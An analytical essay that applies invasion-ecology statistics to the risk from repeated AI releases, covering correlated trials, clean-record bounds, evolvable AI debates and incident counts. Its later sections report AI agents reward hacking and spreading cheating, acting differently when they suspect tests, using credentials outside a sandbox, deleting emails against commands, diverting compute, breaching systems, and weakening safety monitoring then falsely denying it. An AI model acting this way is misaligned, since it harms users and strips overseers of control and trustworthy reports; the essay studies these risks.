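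Dung beetles provide a real case of a shared cause. Australian government scientists imported 43 species between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung, and *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan, 2016) analysed the outcome for two of them. One, *Onthophagus gazella*, was released 293 times in groups of 53 to 7,380 beetles. Group size made little difference to success, although large groups should have done much better than small ones if each beetle had been an independent trial. All 37 releases failed where the average temperature in the wettest three months was below 15 degrees, and all 172 succeeded where it was above 25 degrees. The beetles at a site all faced the same climate, so adding more of them did not add more independent trials.

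The second species, *Onitis alexis*, fits the independent formula better. Larger groups were more likely to establish, and the formula described the 98 releases about as well as one that let conditions vary between sites. A single beetle had an average chance of about 0.0019 of founding a population. If that chance applied everywhere, a group of 60 would succeed 11 per cent of the time and a group of 2,000 would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Group size alone still did not predict well which releases would succeed.

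Duncan's formula for varying conditions is useful for the cases in between. It treats *p* as uncertain and describes the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1, with two constants *α* and *β*. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B is the beta function. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 999, the average of *p* is again 0.001, and the formula simplifies to *N*/(999 + *N*). A thousand releases then bring a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 63 per cent if we knew that *p* was exactly 0.001. If all releases share a single unknown *p*, this kind of uncertainty can only lower the chance of at least one disaster, compared with using the average.

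### When one release makes the next more dangerous

Releases can also help each other, and then the independent formula gives too low a figure. The Allee effect, which holds back very small populations, is one reason, and the National Academies chapter allows for it by adding an exponent *c* greater than 1:

1 − e^(−*αN*^*c*)

Here *α* is close to the chance that a single organism founds a population. If ten ships each discharge ten animals in places far apart, the chance that at least one group establishes is about 27 per cent when *α* = 0.001 and *c* = 1.5. If all ten ships discharge in the same harbour in the same week, the animals form one group of 100 and the chance is 63 per cent. The closer together small releases are in space and time, the more they act like one large release.

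A disaster that takes several steps creates a similar problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent has 100 attempts in total, each with a probability of 0.001 of passing the next milestone. Its chance of finishing is about one in ten billion if every failure sends it back to the start, but about four in a million, tens of thousands of times higher, if it keeps its progress.

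A shared cause makes multi-step disasters more likely and single-step disasters less likely. Suppose a single hidden fact decides every attempt, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it favours the agent. The agent then has a 1 per cent chance of passing two milestones in two attempts. If the attempts were independent, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance would be 0.01 per cent. So correlation between the risks is not reassuring until we know whether the disaster requires one thing to go wrong or several.

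### What a clean record shows

After 1,000 harmless releases, it is tempting to conclude that the releases are safe. The usual way to test this is to find the largest *p* that would still produce such a record 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this bound for small medical trials in which nobody suffers the side effect. For *n* = 1,000 it is about 0.3 per cent. For all but small samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial has found no cases of a particular side effect.

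The 0.3 per cent bound is the risk per release at which 1,000 releases would pass without a disaster only one time in twenty. At that risk, the next 1,000 releases would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

The 95 per cent figure is the worst case consistent with the record, not a forecast. A forecast also depends on what we believed beforehand. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of a disaster in the next 1,000 releases is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent. If we started instead from the shared flaw that gives each release a risk of 0.1, a hundred clean releases would lower the flaw's probability from 1 per cent to less than one in a million. A clean record is much weaker evidence against small risks. If the flaw gave each release a risk of only one in 10,000, a thousand clean releases would lower its probability only from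 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

Growth also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If the number of releases doubles every year, the coming year brings slightly more releases than all previous years combined. A clean record of any length is therefore still consistent with a 95 per cent chance of disaster within the next year.

The number of releases can overstate the evidence, too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it, how many patients were studied and for how long. If releases double every year and harm takes three years to show, only about one release in eight is old enough for a disaster to have appeared. A record of 1,000 clean releases then counts as only about 125, and the upper bound on the risk per release rises from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent. Invasive species often take much longer than three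 years to do noticeable damage.

Conditions can also change. Releases of the beetle *Onthophagus gazella* succeeded all 172 times at the warm sites and failed every time at the cold sites. Someone who had released it only at the warm sites would, by the same method, have put the chance of failure below 1.7 per cent.

AI developers face the same problem when they test for dangerous abilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. They calculate over how many attempts one can be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task. The answer is at least 169 attempts if failures send the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both answers assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, which the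 test can't check.

Tests that find no failures can still provide information about the risk of failure in wider use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each request, the probability that a model will respond in an unwanted way, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows. The team used this pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many requests as it had tested. This method improves on the rule of three, but it works only for harm that testers can describe in advance and that appears in a single response.

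### Harm that ends the series

People can change what they do after a harm they can recover from. Suppose each release starts with a one in a thousand risk of disaster, and each disaster leads to a new rule that halves the risk. The first disaster comes after about 1,000 releases, the second after another 2,000 and the third after another 4,000. A million releases would then cause roughly ten disasters instead of a thousand. Something like this happened in the Great Lakes, where continuing invasions led governments to close the gap in the ballast rules.

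An irreversible disaster that affects everyone ends the series, so nobody can apply the lesson and only the chance of at least one disaster matters. This changes the comparison between independent and shared risks. Both columns of the earlier table have one expected disaster in 1,000 releases if the series continues after each one. If the harm is recoverable, independent risks mean a few scattered disasters, while shared risks mean a 1 per cent chance of about a hundred. If the harm is irreversible, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent with independent risks and 1 per cent with shared risks.

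Species invasions lie somewhere in between. When a predator wipes out the only population of an island bird, the species is gone for good, but people on the next island can still tighten their inspections. This kind of lesson requires a second place where the disaster has not happened yet. *The precipice* quotes a warning from Ord's book that humanity lacks the foresight to avoid mistakes "from which we could never recover".

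A clean record is also harder to interpret when a disaster would have left nobody to keep it. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argues that natural threats such as asteroids can't pose a risk as high as 1 per cent per century, because humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries. At that level of risk, the chance of lasting so long would be about two in a billion. But any species that can look back over its own history has survived so far, whatever the risk was.

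Evidence from outside that history avoids part of the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on how long other mammal species have lasted, that puts the natural risk of human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. That is about one in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure of one in 10,000. Natural risks have probably changed little in 200,000 years, so a long record helps us estimate them. Records for new technologies are much shorter. Even if we ignore the problem of missing observers, 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are consistent with a constant risk of up to 3.6 per cent a year.

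## Are AI releases like arriving species?

The arithmetic of repeated trials carries over to AI only if releases resemble arriving species in several ways. An argument from the first-record curve to AI would assume, roughly, that developers keep releasing more systems, that the total isn't levelling off, and that a released system stays in the world without anyone's support. It would also assume that each release is a separate chance for something to go wrong, and that this chance isn't shrinking fast enough to offset the growth in releases. Finally, it would assume that people record the failures, so that past releases can be used to estimate the chance.

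### Published comparisons

To estimate the risk from AI, Freitas-Groff groups island invasions with the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, projected extinctions of mammals under human influence, and versions of these figures that allow for humans being exceptional. The estimates of the share of species that die out over fifty years range from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted average is 6.7 per cent, but their geometric mean, which gives low estimates more influence, is only 0.5 per cent.

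For comparison, the weighted average is 0.005 per cent for known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons, and about 4 per cent for past inventions that looked threatening. Freitas-Groff concludes that the more we rely on what humans did to other animals, the more we should worry about AI. Taken together, the classes put the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent. The average estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is 16 to 26 per cent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough.

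Most of the species figures give the share of existing species that a newcomer wiped out, but adding up the risk from many AI releases requires the share of newcomers that wipe anything out. These shares are not interchangeable. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but about nine in ten established alien species have no recorded harm. Only the island bird figure measures how risk rises with each arrival. It is about 0.6 percentage points of extra extinction risk per introduced predator, and introduced predators are unusually destructive.

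*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superhuman AI, cites rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes in Guam and rats on oceanic islands as small introductions that came to dominate an ecosystem. These are some of the worst cases among tens of thousands of alien species, so they show what can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues the opposite, that rivals with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. That fits most alien species better. But the argument is about parties that all have some power over one another, whereas the fear about AI is of a newcomer that far outmatches everyone else.

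Two other comparisons with biology are about evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and armies will favour AI systems that spread at human expense. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS about AI that can evolve. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they predict that selfish copying would lead to cheating, parasitism and manipulation.

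The comparison with invasive species entered that debate through a TechRadar headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The quoted words do not appear in the article itself. The press release, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, compares AI with the rabies virus, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and pesticide-resistant pests. The closest it comes to describing an invasion is a warning that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

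None of these comparisons uses the First Records Database or any other count of arrivals over time, and nobody seems to have used such a count to estimate the risk from AI.

### Are releases still rising?

The answer depends on whether one counts large models, public repositories or agents as releases. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models that took over 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass this and other thresholds by the end of 2028. Public repositories are usually counted on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, CNA reported in October 2026 on the uptake of Muse, Meta's personal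 agent.

| Unit | Count or forecast |
|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations | More than 30 by June 2025, 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| Models above 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new ones a year, 2025 to 2028 |
| Models on Hugging Face | One million in September 2024, over two million by the end of 2025 |
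| People in the US and Canada with a Muse account | More than 10 million after a month and a half |

Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to grow faster each year, partly because training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. If the threshold instead rises with the largest training run, they expect a nearly constant 14 to 16 models to pass it each year. The rate of new frontier models would then have reached a plateau while their total kept climbing, as with alien plants.

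What to count depends on the harm. If the danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, the relevant count is the 14 to 16 frontier models. If it comes from a rare wrong action in everyday use, the amount of use matters more. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity available for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, a pace it expects to slow. The Hugging Face figure is the least informative for most purposes, because many entries are modified copies of a few base models.

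The pool of species that could arrive is limited, even if trade keeps enlarging it. AI developers create the models they release, so they can't run out in the same way, although shortages of money, chips or electricity could slow them down. The total number of AI releases has so far risen by every count, but if Kumar and Manning are right, the pace of frontier releases is not rising. The AI record is also short, since GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, came out in 2023, whereas ecologists have two centuries of usable records.

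### Does a released system survive on its own?

No AI system is known to have become established without human help, as an alien species can. AI systems run on chips and electricity that someone pays for, and they stop running when the payments stop.

The debate over evolvable AI is largely about how soon this could change. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which the systems that spread best take over without anyone choosing them. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program the ecologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Some became parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Hosts that resisted the parasites then appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites.

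The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 with a commentary called *Domesticated, not feral*, and he gives the argument at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He thinks today's AI systems are like livestock, because people choose which ones reproduce and mostly choose obedient ones. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests that version. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that the tests are coding benchmarks set by people, so the process is still breeding.

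Boudry also has to deal with models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are public. Anyone can copy and change these models, so no single breeder is in charge. He answers that medieval crops and dogs had no central breeding programme either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes one selfish type less likely to win everywhere. This is a good answer to who does the selecting, but a weaker one to whether anyone can stop the copying, since a model file costs almost nothing to store and one irresponsible user is enough to start an experiment that everyone else would refuse.

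The two sides also disagree about control. Breeders selected cows for milk, and better milkers were no harder to keep in a field. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say will narrow the cognitive gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry points to chess computers, which far outplay every grandmaster but haven't become harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves, while an agent may have passwords, a web browser and permission to run code. The chess example therefore supports Boudry's claim that ability alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, but it is weaker evidence that more capable AI will be no harder to control.

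According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the April paper accepted that people still provide AI's upkeep and that no known agent could fully copy itself. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited work in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. Copying resembles reproduction more than establishment. A hornet queen that builds one nest has reproduced, but her descendants still have to survive the winter. To establish itself, an escaped AI system would have to keep finding computers that nobody switches off. It might also need other agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff, which seems similar to the Allee effect in very small animal populations.

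The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. In *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper, Boudry and Simon Friederich agreed that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and thinks it would then be very hard to eradicate, because every incomplete attempt would favour the copies that evade it. He doubts this would be a catastrophe. Defenders have been in an arms race with computer viruses, the nearest existing case, for decades, and have always caught up before every computer was infected.

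Müller and colleagues reply that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should act on the worst that experts consider possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution has killed people, for example when governments suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots, even though Covid caused them far more often. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

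A regulator would need a way to tell when a system is getting close to independence. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether the system can start new copies, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist, whether something generates variation, whether some variants do better than others, and what the system can reach, such as browsers or cloud computers. They don't include a separate test for whether a system can pay for its own upkeep, though one of their proposed limits on releases, a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves, comes close to covering this.

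Independence also matters less for AI than for species, because an AI system can do harm while people are still maintaining it, whereas a garden plant usually becomes a problem after it escapes. Hendrycks, in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, suggests that companies will come to depend on systems built into power grids or the internet, which may become too disruptive to switch off. People could then keep a harmful system running for years. The premise is still false in the ecologist's sense, because AI systems need people to keep them running. A weaker version is true of models with public weights, which can stay in use after their developer withdraws them.

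### Is each release a separate trial?

The two million models on Hugging Face amount to far fewer than two million separate trials. If a base model has a flaw, many of the models adapted from it probably have it too. Even models from rival companies have much in common. Hendrycks notes that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse successful architectures, data sets and training environments.

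He also mentions an advantage of variety. Farmers plant different seeds so that one disease can't destroy the whole crop, and a varied population of AI systems would likewise be less prone to failing all at once. But variety is also one of the three conditions for natural selection, along with inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes each new model as more fuel for that process. More variety would therefore make the releases more like separate trials, but it would also give selection more to work on.

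Developers carry fixes as well as flaws from one release to the next. Boudry says that AI companies invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, a failure in one release lowers the risk in the next, whereas one hornet queen's failure doesn't change another's chances. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for the prompts, memories, tools and model merges behind each high-impact system. Their concern is evolution, but forecasters could also use these records to group releases by common origin and count the groups instead of individual files.

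Failures can also spread between systems after release. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

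If a cheating agent drew in 44 per cent of its neighbours, an agent with three honest neighbours would draw in 1.3 of them on average, enough for the cheating to keep growing. The effect of a single neighbour may well be smaller, since some agents could have had several cheating neighbours. But the difference between 44 and 2 per cent is far too large to fit a model in which each agent fails or behaves independently.

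Useful strategies could spread between unrelated AI agents through text, code or files. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares this with the spread of plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another, sometimes across species. The comparison is limited because, unlike bacteria, AI agents can plan ahead. But it suggests a defence in which surrounding agents watch for misbehaviour that no central monitor could see.

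The premise that releases are independent is the weakest of the five. The formula based on it will usually overstate the risk of a disaster that needs only one flaw and understate the risk of one that requires several agents to fail together.

### Is each release getting safer fast enough?

Again, how fast the risk must fall depends on whether it is counted per model or per unit of use. If 14 to 16 frontier models come out every year, any steady fall in the risk per model lowers the yearly total. If the danger grows with use, and use grows as fast as Epoch's estimate of agent capacity, the risk per unit of use has to fall by 78 per cent a year just to keep the yearly total constant.

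Some tests show falls that large. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, a drop of 92 per cent. If that drop carried over to real use, it would more than offset a year of growth at the 2026 pace.

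Whether it carries over to the real world is uncertain, because the newer model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Hendrycks illustrated the general problem in 2023 with Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. An AI system that can recognise a test could pass it in the same way, with or without anything like an intention to deceive.

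Müller and colleagues add that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe outward behaviour without understanding what produces it, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. But breeders could tolerate rare failures because one dangerous dog does limited damage and its owner can put it down. The argument from breeding works for AI failures on that scale but is much less reassuring about larger ones.

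Models' abilities have also been growing quickly. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The test had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access, so a real company would probably be a harder target. But misbehaviour by a model that can do this could cause much more harm than the same misbehaviour by its predecessor. The chance of serious harm could therefore rise even if the chance of misbehaviour falls.

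Developers can also withdraw a faulty system, which people can rarely do with an established species. In this respect AI releases look more like cars or medicines. One of Freitas-Groff's other reference classes covers product defects, using recalls of cars and meat and withdrawals of drugs. The average share of products with a serious defect is 2.3 per cent, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to 58.5 per cent. A recall works well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded or undo harm done before anyone noticed the fault.

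The method of Jones and colleagues is the most useful tool for forecasting rare faults. If *p* is the chance that the riskiest of *n* requests gets an unwanted response, −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. They fit this line to results from the riskiest test requests and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test requests has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives the last three rows of the table (all the figures are invented).

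| Requests | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 10 million (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

In this example, a small trial would probably catch no dangerous answers, but one request among ten million would get such an answer about once in every 15 attempts. A developer could discover this before release and retrain the model. The forecast assumes that the test requests resemble those real users will send, but someone deliberately seeking a dangerous answer will send different ones. The forecast is also of little use for long tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of steps.

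Nobody has measured the risk of serious harm across a series of releases in a consistent way. In at least one company's tests, systems have become much less likely to misbehave, but a misbehaving system could now do more damage. The premise may be true for the most serious harms, though that is a judgement, and it looks doubtful for everyday failures that developers can see and correct.

### Do the records show how often AI fails?

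The best-known list of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, to which people submit reported cases, many of them from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. As with first records, the count can rise because more people are looking, and both public interest in AI and the number of users rose over the same period.

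Such counts can easily mislead. In March 2026, a commentary in Fortune listed three cases from three weeks. One AI agent had published an attack on a software engineer who rejected its code, another had bulk-deleted a Meta safety director's emails despite her commands to stop, and a Chinese agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The commentary concluded, "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." But the failure rate could have risen, the number of users could have grown while the rate stayed constant, or journalists could have begun to notice more of a constant number of failures. No law required anyone to disclose the cryptocurrency case, so others like it may have gone unreported.

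Developers' own disclosures have the same weakness. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The company's agents may have behaved better after June, or later cases may not yet have been published, as with the most recent first records. In one June case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

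In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents. When METR began testing, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so its count of incidents could now rise even if its agents behave as before.

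Other companies' counts reflect different choices about what to include. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, but its list omits a case that UK government testers reported. New laws will also change the counts. California has required large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act*. A jump in reports in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a jump in failures.

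AI incident records have a further problem because, unlike an insect, an AI agent can weaken the monitoring meant to detect it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Such failures make later incidents harder to detect, so the missing cases may differ from the recorded ones in the respect that matters most.

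The published cases show that AI agents sometimes misbehave in real use, and each count of cases is a minimum. To estimate a rate, we would also need to know how many agent runs people monitored in the same months and how likely they were to notice a failure.
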